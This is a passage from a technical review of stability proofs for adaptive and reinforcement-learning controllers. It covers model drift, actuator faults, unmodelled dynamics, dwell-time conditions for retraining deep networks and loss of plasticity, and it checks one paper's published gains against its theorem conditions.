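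During a steady drift, the lags of the identifier, critic and actor add up. Suppose the small system's drift coefficient rises from 1 at 0.1 per second and the identifier's estimate lags by 0.05. The ideal critic weight rises 1.5 times as fast as the coefficient, so the outdated model makes the critic's target 0.075 too low. The critic lags this target by another 0.15 if its own error decays at rate 1, and the actor adds 0.05 if it follows the critic at rate 3. The feedback gain is then 0.275 too low. The gain would have to be 2 too low to destabilise the system, so on this estimate the controller could follow a drift about seven times as fast.

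### Policy iteration with an error at every step

The clearest results on learning with a wrong model concern linear systems with quadratic costs. Pang, Bian and Jiang (2020), in *Robust Policy Iteration for Continuous-time Linear Quadratic Regulation*, treat policy iteration itself as a dynamical system. Its state is the matrix Pᵢ that gives the cost of the i-th policy, and its input is the error made in evaluating that policy. If the iteration starts close enough to the optimal matrix P* and the errors are small enough, then

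|Pᵢ − P*| ≤ σⁱ|P₀ − P*| + c · (largest error)/(1 − σ), with σ < 1

This is a local ISS result. A corollary allows any stabilising starting policy, but how large the errors can be then depends on that policy. Pang and colleagues also apply the result to policies learned from data with small unknown disturbances. Pang and Jiang (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove the discrete-time version and list wrong estimates of the dynamics among the errors it covers.

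In the small system, evaluating the policy u = −kx with an error Δ leads to the next gain

3 + (k − 3)²/(2(k − 1)) + Δ

If |Δ| never exceeds 0.5, the gain ends up between 2.5 and about 3.6, whatever stabilising policy the learner starts from. The gain stays above 1 throughout learning, so every policy the learner produces stabilises the system.

These theorems assume that the true system is fixed. *Convergence and Robustness of Value and Policy Iteration* (Song, Wu and Iannelli, 2024) proves ISS bounds for both methods when the model estimate changes at every iteration but the true system stays fixed. If the true system also drifts, the change in P* between iterations acts as an additional error, so the bounds should extend to slow drift, provided that the same σ holds for every system along the way.

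Policy iteration and value iteration can behave very differently after a sudden change in the dynamics. Suppose the system x⁺ = 2x + u, with stage cost x² + u², changes to x⁺ = 4x + u, and the learner knows the new model at once. The old policy, u = −1.62x, no longer stabilises the system. If policy iteration evaluates it anyway, the evaluation equation gives a cost of −0.77x², which is impossible, and the "improved" policy is u = 13.7x. Value iteration instead combines the old value function with the new model, which gives u = −3.24x and a next state of 0.76x. Song and colleagues' version of policy iteration also avoids the failure in this example, because it computes a new policy with the new model before evaluating anything.

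With an exact model, value iteration converges from any positive semidefinite starting matrix. In a simulation with three state variables, Song and colleagues started value iteration and policy iteration from zero, and only value iteration converged. They also claim, wrongly, that policy iteration can start from any positive semidefinite matrix if the system is stable without control. In one counterexample, A has the rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), the input acts only on the second variable with R = 1, and the starting matrix has the rows (9, −9) and (−9, 9). This system is stable without control, but the first policy makes the state grow by a factor of about 2.3 per step.

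Song and colleagues give no explicit size for the region in which their ISS bounds hold, so an engineer can't tell from their results whether a particular fault is small enough for the bounds to apply.

### What is missing for deep networks

The linear-quadratic proofs rely on a single optimal matrix and on updates that contract near it. A deep network has many sets of ideal weights, and nobody has proved that its updates contract in the same way. Those ideal weights can also move infinitely fast even when the system changes slowly, which is a problem for the drift argument.

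For example, the two-weight identifier w₁w₀x starts with an exact model, w₀ = 1 and w₁ = −1, and the true drift coefficient then rises steadily from −1 to 2. As the coefficient approaches zero, the nearest ideal weights shrink towards zero and their speed grows without limit, so no finite d bounds that speed.

Gradient descent also fails to follow the change. It keeps the two weights exactly opposite, so their product can never become positive, and the model gets stuck at zero. The policy u = −1.73x is optimal for this model but leaves the real system unstable, with dx/dt = 0.27x. More data do not help, because the Jacobian is zero there. Weights that are only nearly opposite eventually escape, but the deviation may be very large by then. The one-weight identifier mx does not have this problem.

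Adapting only the last layer avoids this problem. In *Control-Theoretic Techniques for Online Adaptation of Deep Neural Networks in Dynamical Systems*, Elkins and Fahimi (2024) trained a network to predict the motion of a simulated Van der Pol oscillator, then changed one of the oscillator's parameters from 1 to 1.5. While the network was running, they adapted its last layer with the super-twisting algorithm, a method from control theory that can bring an error to zero in finite time. They prove that the prediction error reaches zero if the target signal's second derivative is bounded and the gains are suitable. If the estimate of how the network's input is changing is noisy, the error stays bounded but may not reach zero.

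This theorem doesn't prove any of the three stability claims, because it doesn't bound the weights or the physical state and doesn't involve a policy. The update makes the network's output follow the measured signal almost regardless of what the inner layers have learned, so random inner layers would usually work as well. Like the observer in Makumi and colleagues' design, the update gives an accurate value only at the current state, which is not enough for a critic that also learns at other states.

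### Faults in the control input

A damaged control surface changes the control effectiveness g, which Makumi and colleagues assume to be known. Their identifier would attribute the missing control effect to the drift. In the small system, if the input keeps only 30 percent of its effect, the drift appears to be 3.1x instead of x under the policy u = −3x. The actor then raises the gain, which further increases the apparent drift.

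When the input has lost half its effect or more, no gain is optimal for the drift it produces, so the gain keeps rising as long as the data are informative. The state converges once the gain exceeds 3.3, but the weights have no equilibrium. When the input has lost only 20 percent of its effect, the gain settles at about 4.5, compared with an optimum of 3.4.

*Data-based reinforcement learning approximate optimal control for an uncertain nonlinear system* (Deptula, Bell and colleagues, 2020) estimates the drift and the control-effectiveness fault together. Separating the two requires informative data, because under a fixed policy u = −ax only their combined effect on the motion can be measured. The paper uses a relaxed excitation condition and a Lyapunov analysis to prove exponential convergence. Makumi and colleagues cite this method as a way to handle an unknown g.

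Another option is to start from a policy that tolerates every expected fault. In one example, *Global Adaptive Dynamic Programming for Continuous-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2014) lets two actuator gains take any constant value between 50 and 100 percent. The initial policy stabilises the system throughout this range, so the learner doesn't have to restore stability. Seven learning updates, four seconds apart, then reduce the cost. The example doesn't show what happens if the fault worsens during learning.

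A controller can also try to cancel the change, so that the learning problem and its ideal weights stay the same. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Optimization for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (Bai, Chan and colleagues, 2025) estimates all unexplained motion with an observer and subtracts it through the control input. In the small system with 30 percent effectiveness, perfect cancellation would turn u = −3x into u = −10x. This would restore dx/dt = −2x at a cost only 9 percent above the new optimum.

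Cancelling a change in the dynamics can be wasteful when the change is helpful. If the drift becomes −4x, the controller applies u = 2x and pushes the state away from the target to restore the old motion, at almost five times the optimal cost. The stability theorem of Bai and colleagues also assumes much of what it is meant to prove, including that the cancellation works and that the weight errors are uniformly ultimately bounded (UUB). They tested the design only in numerical experiments.

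Some methods adapt to faults but have no stability proof. *Fault-Tolerant Control of Degrading Systems with On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a learner that controls the valves in a simulated aircraft fuel-transfer system while the system degrades. The learner responds to changing rewards, so it doesn't need to detect faults. On average, performance declined more slowly under the learner than with all valves open or all closed, but these are weak baselines, and the paper leaves convergence guarantees to later work.

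### Fast dynamics that the model leaves out

The small system is stable at every feedback gain above 1, so a steadily rising gain does not destabilize it. Real actuators respond with a delay, however, and at a high enough gain the delayed feedback amplifies the deviation.

In 1985, Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein showed that this could destabilise adaptive controllers that had global stability proofs. Their model of the system was

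dy/dt = −y + 2u

The simulated system also had fast dynamics, decaying at 15 per second, that the model left out. According to the model, the feedback u = −ky is stable for every positive k. With the fast dynamics included, it is stable only for k below about 17, and at that limit the system starts to oscillate at 16.1 radians per second. Rohrs and colleagues found that a reference signal at certain frequencies, or a persistent disturbance at any frequency, could drive the gain k past the limit. They concluded that engineers couldn't rely on the adaptive algorithms of the time in practice.

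The simplified learning rule dk/dt = y² shows how this happens. It raises the gain k until the measured output y is zero. Without noise or fast dynamics, the output converges to zero and the gain stops rising. If the measurement noise is a sine wave of amplitude 0.5 at 16.1 radians per second, the measured output never settles at zero, so the gain rises by at least 0.125 per second on average. Near the limit, the system amplifies the noise, which makes the gain rise faster, and the gain passes 17 in less than a minute.

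Karl Åström defended the approach in reply, arguing that the failures depended on the choice of input signals and that adaptation works if the input excites the system at the low frequencies where the model is accurate. Other researchers changed the algorithms. Petros Ioannou and Petar Kokotović added leakage, while others limited the gains or stopped the adaptation when errors were small.

With leakage, the rule becomes dk/dt = y² − 0.1k, and the gain in the example settles near 1.5. If the noise is twice as strong, the gain still exceeds the limit. Stopping adaptation when errors are small requires a bound on the noise, and limiting the gain requires some knowledge of the neglected dynamics. These modifications therefore replaced a global guarantee with one that holds only for limited disturbances and modelling errors.

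In *Robust Adaptive Dynamic Programming for Optimal Nonlinear Control Design*, Jiang and Jiang (2013) described unmodelled dynamics as a remaining gap in the ADP literature and used robust nonlinear control to address it. Makumi and colleagues' design includes leakage and limits on the learning rates, but its Lyapunov functions contain no actuator dynamics. Their simulation uses observer gains of 30 and 100, which make the observer fast enough to react to dynamics like those that Rohrs and colleagues left out. If such dynamics delayed an actuator's response, the observer would include the difference between the commanded and delivered input in its drift estimate, and the critic would learn from the resulting model.

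## Can the networks be retrained in operation without losing the guarantee?

A controller can retrain its networks in operation and stay provably bounded if each weight replacement raises the Lyapunov function by a limited amount and the learner has time to recover before the next one. The main proofs for retrained networks in ADP assume that the new inner layers fit the old analysis, rather than deriving such a limit. Boundedness also does not guarantee that the network can still learn, and long experiments with deep reinforcement learning show that it may not.

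### Fast output weights and slow inner layers

If the inner layers of a deep network stay fixed, the network is linear in its output weights, and the simpler proofs for linear learners apply. The two-speed scheme uses this by adapting the output weights continuously with a Lyapunov-derived rule, while a parallel process retrains the inner layers on stored data and replaces the ones in use from time to time. Updating all layers continuously avoids this replacement step, but the proofs for that method hold only near a set of ideal weights.

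*Deep Model Reference Adaptive Control* (Girish Joshi and Girish Chowdhary, 2019) described the scheme for controllers that make a system follow a reference model. Runhan Sun and colleagues developed a Lyapunov-based version in 2022. In 2023, Max Greene, Zachary Bell, Scott Nivison and Warren Dixon used it for the identifier of an ADP controller.

The inner layers need training targets, but sensors do not measure the unknown part of the dynamics, so Joshi and Chowdhary use the output layer's running estimates as targets. Their learner stores a new estimate only if it differs enough from earlier ones, because successive states resemble each other. *Asynchronous Deep Model Reference Adaptive Control* (2020) gives a theorem bounding the tracking error and the output-weight error for every feature set in a given family, and concludes that the estimates are admissible targets.

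Bounded estimates can still be wrong. The two-weight tracking controller in an earlier section followed its path perfectly with a learned drift of 5.5x when the true drift was x. Inner layers trained on that estimate would reproduce the error. Separate bounds for each feature set also do not guarantee a bound when the features switch, just as alternating between two stable matrices can make a deviation grow.

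Joshi and Chowdhary (2021), in *Stochastic Deep Model Reference Adaptive Control*, replace the network with a Bayesian one, which gives confidence intervals for its predictions. They claim boundedness under asynchronous updates and argue that the controller's randomness keeps the data informative.

Makumi trains both the output weights and the inner layers to match measured changes in the state instead of self-made targets. Integrating the dynamics over a short window gives the change in the state, which sensors can measure. In a simulation, a pursuer had to herd an evader whose reactions it did not know. The deep network's estimate of those reactions came within 10 percent of the truth during the 35-second run, while a single-layer network with 256 output weights came within 50 percent.

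### What a swap does to the Lyapunov function

In the two-weight identifier w₁w₀x, again with true drift x, the inner-layer weight w₀ and the output weight w₁ both start at 1. Suppose the parallel process retrains both and finds w₀ = 0.25 and w₁ = 4, which also fit the drift exactly, but passes only w₀ to the controller. The controller keeps w₁ = 1, so its model changes from x to 0.25x. If the actor and critic match the model, the feedback gain falls from 3 to 2, and the deviation shrinks half as fast. The pair w₀ = w₁ = −1 is exact too, but passing only that w₀ would lower the gain to 1, and the deviation would stay constant instead of shrinking.

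The swap leaves the physical state and w₁ unchanged but moves the ideal output weight from 1 to 4. The weight error therefore jumps from 0 to 3, and its term in the Lyapunov function, half the squared error, jumps from 0 to 4.5.

A proof can allow for such jumps. Suppose that the Lyapunov function V satisfies

dV/dt ≤ −λV + C between swaps, and (V after) ≤ μ · (V before) + κ at each swap

with μ at least 1 and κ at least 0. If at least T seconds pass between swaps, the values Vₖ just after successive swaps satisfy

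Vₖ₊₁ ≤ μ[e^(−λT)Vₖ + (C/λ)(1 − e^(−λT))] + κ

The sequence stays bounded if the factor μe^(−λT) is below 1, which gives the dwell-time condition

T > ln(μ)/λ

For μ = 4 and λ = 0.5 per second, the swaps must be more than 2.8 seconds apart. In the long run, V just after a swap is then at most

[μ(C/λ)(1 − e^(−λT)) + κ] / (1 − μe^(−λT))

The denominator is close to zero when T barely meets the condition, so the guaranteed bound is then very large.

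Textbook dwell-time arguments often leave out κ, but weight swaps need it. In the example V was zero before the swap, so no factor μ can account for a jump to 4.5. If the ideal weights move by at most D, a weight error of size e grows to at most e + D, and for any s above 0

½(e + D)² ≤ (1 + s) · ½e² + (1 + 1/s) · ½D²

So μ = 1 + s and κ = (1 + 1/s)D²/2. The number s appears only in the proof and can be as small as necessary, so any positive dwell time keeps V bounded if D is bounded and λ stays the same. The important question is then how large the bound on V is. The table uses λ = 0.5 and C = 0.1, and its last two columns describe the same swap, with D = 3.

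| Dwell time (seconds) | Bound on V: μ = 4, κ = 0 | Bound on V: μ = 4, κ = 6 | Bound on V: μ = 2, κ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | none | 35 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 62 | 17 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 10 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 7.0 | 9.5 |

If the proof's inequalities hold only while V is below 8, these calculations justify a dwell time of 10 seconds but not one of 5 seconds. The designer has to ensure that the effects of the jumps die out and that the jumps stay inside the operating region.

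Many tiny swaps act like the slow drift in the previous section. In Makumi's herding simulation, the inner layers take one optimiser step about 45 times a second, which leaves almost no time to recover between swaps. The bound then depends on how far the ideal output weights move per second.

### Dwell time and retraining in Makumi's dissertation

Makumi analyses both switching with a dwell time and retraining of deep networks, but in separate chapters. The dwell-time analysis covers a controller that switches between several cost functions, each with its own actor and critic. This controller uses a linear identifier and does not retrain inner layers.

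If the small system switches from the running cost 3x² + u² to 120x² + u², V* rises fourfold, from 3x² to 12x², so μ = 4. The aircraft's state is the same before and after the switch.

Makumi's rule selects the cost function with the lowest estimated remaining cost. With exact critics, a switch could never raise V*. If every critic is within e of the true value, a switch raises V* by at most 2e, so the designer could bound the jump by bounding the critics' errors. Makumi instead notes that the Lyapunov function may rise at a switch and cites a general dwell-time theorem.

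The simulation uses a dwell time of 0.25 seconds, which Makumi does not derive from μ and λ. With μ = 4, a dwell time that short would require λ to exceed 5.5 per second. The state converged in 2.08 seconds with the switching controller, compared with 2.97 for the fastest single controller. Makumi also reports a 37 percent lower total cost, but this is weaker evidence because the switching controller's total adds up different cost functions, each only while it is active.

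The chapters that retrain deep networks use no dwell time. Makumi assumes that the retrained features always stay within a fixed distance of the ideal ones. The ideal output weights are then the same for every retraining, and a single Lyapunov function covers all of them without a jump.

With bounded activation functions, this assumption is easy to meet but may guarantee little. Tanh features lie between −1 and 1, so the difference between two vectors of 64 features has length at most 16, regardless of retraining. The proof must include that difference as a permanent approximation error, which can make the final bound very large. In the two-weight example with w₀ = 0.25, the output weight adapts to 4 and the model becomes exact. A Lyapunov function that still measures the distance to 1 ends with a weight error of 3, so the theorem's final ball must be large enough to include that error.

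Makumi also applies the two-speed scheme to the critic. The parallel process retrains the critic's inner layers to reduce the squared Bellman error. An extra term in the training objective pulls the policy towards a trusted exploration policy while the learner's Bellman error is large. Replacing a shallow critic with this one cut the mean absolute Bellman error from 33.96 to 1.68, but the mean tracking error hardly changed, from 38.0 to 37.94, and convergence was only 5 percent faster.

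### The observer that retrains every two seconds

Tochukwu Ogri and colleagues use a dwell time with a retrained network in *Safe Output-Feedback Adaptive Optimal Control of Affine Nonlinear Systems*, but the dwell time governs the replacement of stored data. They train the output weights of their deep observer on stored records that contain the observer's own estimates, which are poor early on.

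The learner therefore keeps two stacks of records. It learns from the active stack while it fills the other with newer records. The new stack replaces the active one when it is full, its records are informative enough, and the dwell time has passed.

The waiting time comes from how fast the observer settles. If the squared state error, suitably weighted, starts at or below Ψ₀ and decays at rate r towards a floor c, it is at most

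(Ψ₀ − c)e^(−rt) + c

and this falls to 2c after (1/r) ln((Ψ₀ − c)/c) seconds. With Ψ₀ = 10, c = 1 and r = 0.5, that takes 4.4 seconds. The dwell time must also be long enough for the other errors to reach their bound. Records made with smaller errors reduce the constant term in the next interval, and Ogri and colleagues repeat the argument from interval to interval to show that the guaranteed bound doesn't grow.

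Replacing the stack changes only the rate at which the output weights move, so V does not jump and the condition T > ln(μ)/λ is unnecessary here. An engineer would still have to guess the dwell time, because Ψ₀ and c depend on unknown quantities such as the ideal weights.

No such waiting time applies to the inner layers, which the parallel process retrains every 2 seconds in the simulations. In the proof, the unknown dynamics equal θᵀφ(Φ(x, t)) plus an error. The inner features Φ change at each handover, but the ideal output weights θ are assumed to be one constant matrix, so the analysis does not have to account for a jump.

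The training method makes the assumption more plausible. The parallel process copies the output weights at the start and holds them fixed while it trains the inner layers, so the inner layers learn features that suit those weights. In the two-weight example with w₁ held at 1, training would give w₀ = 1 rather than 0.25.

But the controller's output weights keep adapting during training. Suppose the true drift changes from x to 2x. The parallel process, with w₁ fixed at 1, sets w₀ to 2, while the controller, still using w₀ = 1, adapts w₁ to 2. After the handover the model predicts 4x, because both processes have corrected the same error. Handing over the matching output weight together with the inner layer would prevent this.

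The stored records can also become outdated, because each contains features that the learner computed with the inner layers it had at the time. After a swap from w₀ = 1 to w₀ = 0.25, an old record still moves w₁ towards 1, although the right value is now 4. The learner can't recompute the features, because the stack holds only their integrals over time. Ogri and colleagues describe purging and refilling the stack after retraining in the simulation, but their written algorithm times the purge using the dwell time and the information in the data, regardless of when new inner layers arrive.

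### Testing a network before the swap

A test could replace the assumption about the jump. Before handing over new inner layers, the parallel process could fit new output weights so that the new network matches the old one as closely as possible. It could then compare the two networks across the operating region and reject the swap if they differ by more than a chosen tolerance. This comparison needs no measurements, because the learner can evaluate both networks at any state. An accepted swap would barely change the controller, and the better features would take effect gradually as the output weights adapt.

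In the two-weight example, the fit gives w₁ = 4 and the model's predictions don't change. The weight-based Lyapunov function can still jump, because a remaining error of 0.1 in w₁ becomes 0.4, so half its square grows 16-fold. Rescaling the features to a standard size, or measuring the error in the network's outputs, avoids this artificial jump.

Like the sampled certificates for frozen policies, the comparison covers only the tested states, so it can miss differences between the old and new networks at other states. Agreement with the old network is also not evidence that the new one is accurate. To show that the new features are better, the learner needs recent measurements that it did not use for training.

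After a sudden fault, the old network may be a poor reference. A good actor for the damaged aircraft could differ greatly from the one trained before the damage, and the designer would then reject the policy the aircraft needs under a strict comparison. The designer could instead check that a known Lyapunov function decreases under the new policy, but this requires an accurate enough model of the damaged aircraft.

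Retraining less often also leaves more time for recovery. Rahman and Tabassum (2026) tested less frequent retraining of credit-risk classifiers in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, using 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018. Their rule retrained the classifier only in years when the data had shifted strongly. After moderate shifts, it at most recalibrated the predicted probabilities. Compared with retraining every year, this cut retraining-related costs by about 73 percent and made reliability fluctuate less, but it made the classifier modestly worse at ranking borrowers by risk.

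Part of that advantage may come from hindsight, because Rahman and Tabassum chose the thresholds after computing the results for the whole deployment period. Their volatility measure also counts every change in reliability, including improvements, so a classifier that is equally bad every year has zero volatility.

### Networks that stop learning

Deep networks trained for a long time on changing data can lose the ability to learn, an effect called loss of plasticity. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a long sequence of tasks, each of which involved telling two classes of images apart. Accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot with PPO while repeatedly changing the floor's friction. The robot learned well at first but did worse as the changes accumulated.

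They found that the weights had grown, that many units had become inactive and that the remaining features had become less varied. A bound on the weights addresses only the growth.

For example, suppose the identifier is w₁tanh(w₀x), with both weights clipped to the interval from −10 to 10, and w₀ has reached 10. The true drift is x, and the learner has records at x = 0.5 and x = 1. The tanh unit outputs almost exactly 1 at both states, so the best output weight is 0.75 and the model predicts a drift of 0.75 at both, although the true values are 0.5 and 1. With a learning rate of 1 per second, gradient descent on the two records would need about ten hours to move w₀ from 10 to 9. The inner layer has practically stopped learning, even though both weights and the model error are bounded, as a UUB theorem requires.

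The Jacobian from the earlier proofs has almost no component in the direction of w₀ at these states, so collecting more records there would not help. Leakage with a gain of 0.001 would move w₀ from 10 to 9 in less than two minutes. Dohare and colleagues likewise found that penalising large weights reduces the loss of plasticity.

Leakage cannot revive a rectified linear unit whose input is negative for all the data. Such a unit has zero output and zero gradient, and shrinking all its incoming weights by the same factor leaves its input negative. Dohare and colleagues therefore reset a small fraction of little-used units during training. Each reset unit gets new random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, so it can start learning without disturbing the network's output.

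Hongyao Tang and colleagues linked the effect to the neural tangent kernel in 2025. In their experiments on reinforcement learning with changing tasks, the rank of the kernel matrix fell as plasticity declined, so the data could change the network's outputs in fewer independent ways. Each update also caused larger unintended changes at states outside the training batch. Penalising those changes helped the networks keep learning.

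This creates a dilemma for the two-speed scheme. If the parallel process starts from the current inner layers, the new network inherits their inactive units. Starting from fresh random weights avoids this, but the new features may have little in common with the old ones, and the ideal output weights can change a lot. Fitting the output weights before the handover would make a fresh start much less disruptive.

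### Forgetting what the aircraft no longer does

A network that keeps learning can also lose what it learned earlier. In Makumi's herding simulation, the inner layers train on only the last second of data. This short window suits changing dynamics, but it can erase what the network learned about states the system rarely visits.

Suppose the small system's drift is x + x³/2 and the learner fits the one-weight model mx to the last second of flight. At a deviation of 1.5, the fit gives m ≈ 2.1, and the matching gain of about 4.9 can bring the aircraft back from deviations of up to 2.8. After the aircraft has settled, m returns to about 1 and the gain to 3, which can correct deviations only up to 2. If a gust then pushes the aircraft to 2.5, the controller can't bring it back unless it relearns fast enough. A deep network could represent the cubic term, but training won't necessarily preserve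 that term if all the recent data come from near the target.

Keeping old records prevents this kind of forgetting if the dynamics stay the same. After a fault changes the dynamics, those records no longer describe the aircraft. *Deep Model Reference Adaptive Control* allows extra inputs for conditions that the state does not include. If altitude is one of these inputs, records from low and high altitude can stay in the buffer without contradicting each other. This does not work for a fault that no sensor reports.

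### From recorded data to live operation

A good policy trained on recorded data can get worse when it starts learning online. Offline methods often keep the critic's estimates low for actions that are rare in the data, because overestimating them can make the critic diverge. Mitsuhiko Nakamoto and colleagues showed in 2023 that estimates that are too low can cause this decline.

Suppose the policy's usual action has a true value of 100, but the critic estimates it at 20. During exploration the controller tries another action with a true value of 50, and the critic learns this value correctly. The actor then switches to the worse action, and the return halves until the critic corrects its estimate of the usual one. Nakamoto and colleagues prevent much of this by keeping the critic's estimates at or above the value of a reference policy, such as the one that collected the data. If that policy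 has a value of 60, the critic's estimate for the usual action is at least 60, which is higher than the alternative's 50.

Zhiyuan Zhou and colleagues reported in late 2024 that the critic's values can also become badly wrong if the learner discards the offline data as soon as it goes online. They had the trained policy collect a small amount of new data before the first update. After this warm-up, the learner could improve quickly without the offline data.

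These methods reduce the drop in performance but do not bound the physical state. On an aircraft, the engineer could train the critic on live data before using it to update the actor, but the old policy would have to keep the aircraft stable in the meantime.

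## Do implementations meet the conditions of the proofs?

The gains that Makumi and colleagues list for their 2025 simulation violate at least three conditions of their theorems, one by a factor of 2,700. The simulated system still settled, which is possible because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. But with these gains, the theorems can't explain why the system settled, and they guarantee nothing about another starting point or a changed system.

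### Which conditions can an engineer check?

A designer chooses the learning rates, the leakage and the observer gains. The learner can compute the smallest eigenvalue of its data matrix while it runs, but only for the data collected so far. Nobody can measure the distance to the ideal weights, the approximation error at untested states or the Taylor remainder of a deep network.

A single inequality often mixes all of these. In the actor-critic theorem, the actor's total gain must exceed an expression that contains w̄, the assumed bound on the ideal weights. If the designer sets w̄ at ten times the true value, the gain is ten times higher than necessary. If w̄ is too low, there is no guarantee, and the data may not reveal the mistake.

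Patil and colleagues point out that the universal approximation theorem guarantees that a network of any desired accuracy exists, but doesn't specify how large the network or its weights must be. They therefore let the designer choose the set of allowed weights freely, but give up any guarantee of accuracy. The approximation error on the operating region is still finite, but its size is unknown.

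Clipping the learned weights doesn't help with this. *Online-Learning Deep Neuro-Adaptive Dynamic Inversion Controller for Model Free Control* (Lutes, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) keeps every weight of a deep network below a limit that the user sets. The tracking error e follows de/dt = f̃ − Ke, where K is the feedback gain and f̃ is the network's error. If K = 10 and the network's error is at most 2, the tracking error settles to within 0.2 of zero, but that bound of 2 is an assumption about how well the network learns. The update also multiplies each weight by a positive factor, so no weight can change sign. For example, an identifier mx that starts at m = −0.1 could never reach the correct value of m = 1.

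Some conditions can be checked on paper. For example, Patil and colleagues' controller needs an independent control input for every direction of motion. This rules out a pendulum on a cart, where one force has to control two motions. Other conditions become easier to check when they are weakened. *Concurrent Learning for System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks* (Hart, Patil and colleagues, 2025) requires only finite excitation of the network's Jacobian instead of persistent excitation.

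### Checking one set of published gains

Makumi and colleagues list k₁ = 0.005, k₂ = 0.1, k₃ = 15, k₄ = 0.1 and ν = 0.005, in the notation used earlier for the actor and critic updates. The critic has three weights, and its learning-rate matrix Γ starts at 100 times the identity.

The theorem requires μ, which measures how well the chosen states cover all directions in weight space, to exceed 3k₃/k₂ plus a positive term. With these gains, 3k₃/k₂ is 450.

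The normalisation of the regressor σ makes such a value impossible. At the start, each chosen state contributes a matrix whose trace is

|σ|²/(1 + 0.5|σ|²)² ≤ 0.5

with equality at |σ|² = 2. The average over all chosen states therefore also has a trace of at most 0.5. Since the trace is the sum of three non-negative eigenvalues, the smallest is at most 0.167. Adding more states can't raise this ceiling. Nor can later changes in Γ, because μ has to be a lower bound for all times, including the start.

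Neither of two possible misprints would explain the gap. If the paper had swapped k₃ and k₄, 3k₃/k₂ would fall from 450 to 3, which is still 18 times the ceiling. If Γ started at 1 instead of 100, the ceiling would rise to 16.7, still far below 450. Both errors together wouldn't close the gap either, because the positive term in the condition grows as Γ shrinks. With Γ = 1, that term alone is about 27,000 at the simulation's starting state.

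The condition on the actor's total gain also fails. At the starting state (−5, 5), the matrix G has a norm of about 281, and the paper's ideal weights, (½, 0, 1), have a length of 1.12. The total gain k₃ + k₄ must then exceed about 47, but it is 15.1.

Without persistent excitation, the identifier's theorem requires a leakage gain above 2, as shown earlier, but the listed gain is 0.001. The gain on the observer's sign term must also exceed the rate at which the drift changes, which is about 68 per second at the starting state.

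| Condition | Required value | Value in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the chosen states, μ | above 450 | at most 0.17 |
| Actor's total gain, k₃ + k₄ | above about 47 | 15.1 |
| Identifier's leakage gain, without excitation | above 2 | 0.001 |
| Gain of the observer's sign term | above about 68 | 0.2 |

Persistent excitation could in principle make up for the weak leakage, because the forgetting rate then adds to the decay. But the forgetting rate would have to stay above about 2 per second, so data half a second old would count for little more than a third of their original weight. The recent data would still have to carry information about more than 300 network weights. The paper doesn't list the identifier's maximum forgetting rate, so a reader can't even check whether the rate could stay that high.

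The listed cost is also inconsistent with the optimal value function that the paper presents, ½x₁² + x₂². That function is optimal for the running cost x₁² + x₂² + u², but the listed cost is 0.01x₁² + 3x₂² + 0.6u², which gives an HJB residual of −0.99 instead of zero at x = (1, 0). Either the listed cost is a misprint, or the paper compares its critic with the wrong optimum and the critic's three features may not be able to represent the correct one. If the weight on u² was really 1, the required actor gain drops from 47 to 28, which is still above 15.1.

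### Why the run can work anyway

The actor's gain of 15 makes it follow the critic closely. This is sensible in practice, but it can make the Lyapunov function increase many times over while learning is going well. Suppose the actor already has its ideal weights and the critic doesn't. The actor first copies much of the critic's error, and then both improve together. The Lyapunov function can rise during the copying because it counts the actor's error in full but divides the critic's squared error by the learning rate of 100. In the simulation, both sets of weights start at 0.01, so the actor has nothing to copy at first.

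A Lyapunov function that measured the actor's distance from the critic, rather than from the ideal weights, might suit a fast actor better, but using it would require a different theorem with different conditions.

Tuning the gains to meet the existing theorem's conditions on μ and the total gain would make the controller worse. With the listed normalisation, the first condition limits k₃ to about 0.06k₂, while the second requires k₃ + k₄ to be at least 266k₂, even with the more favourable reading of the cost. The pull towards the critic could then supply only about 0.02 percent of the actor's total gain, and leakage would have to supply the rest. The actor's weights would settle practically at zero, leaving the system with almost no control. It would be unstable, because deviations near the target grow at a rate of 3.9 per second without control. The theorem doesn't certify that outcome,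 because such strong leakage also enlarges the constant l, which the theorem requires to be small.

The designer could instead weaken the normalisation, which raises the upper limit on μ. But this also raises the required actor gain, and both inequalities still contain unknown bounds.

### Four methods with proofs, put to the test

One set of gains could be an isolated case. Wallace and Si examined the problem more broadly for their 2023 review, *Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning Control*. They implemented four methods on which, by their account, most later work in continuous time draws:

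- Integral reinforcement learning alternates between collecting data under a fixed policy and improving that policy.
- Synchronous policy iteration is the method by Vamvoudakis and Lewis that trains an actor and a critic at the same time.
- Robust ADP reuses one batch of data for all policy improvements.
- Continuous-time value iteration also learns from one batch but, strictly speaking, needs no stabilising policy to start from.

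Their main test system has two state variables and a known optimal value function, ½x₁² + x₂² + x₂⁴. They ran each method from a grid of 80 starting points. They began with exactly the three features this function needs, then added an unnecessary one. After that they used seven features that did not include x₂⁴, since a designer normally doesn't know the right features. The last test was a pendulum on a cart, with ten critic features.

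| Test | Integral RL | Synchronous policy iteration | Robust ADP | Value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact features | converged | converged | large errors with strong probing | converged, with some outliers |
| One superfluous feature | converged | converged | large errors with strong probing | failed with strong probing |
| Seven features, x₂⁴ missing | weights diverged | state diverged | weights depended on the starting point | weights diverged |
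| Pendulum on a cart | state diverged | weights froze | no stabilising policy | weights diverged |

Fitting the seven features directly to the known value function gave a visibly accurate approximation, so the methods failed because they did not find good weights from trajectory data.

Wallace and Si attribute much of this to the condition number of the data matrix, which is the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. It bounds how much a relative error in the data can change the weights. At a condition number of 10⁵, an error of 0.001 percent can in the worst case change the weights by 100 percent. For integral reinforcement learning, the average condition number was about 10⁵ with the exact features, 5.6 × 10⁵ with one more, and 5.8 × 10¹¹ with seven. This method allows no probing signal, so its data become less informative as the state settles.

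A rank condition can hold at any of these values. Any positive smallest eigenvalue is enough for a proof in exact arithmetic, but in computations with noisy data, that eigenvalue must be large compared with the errors.

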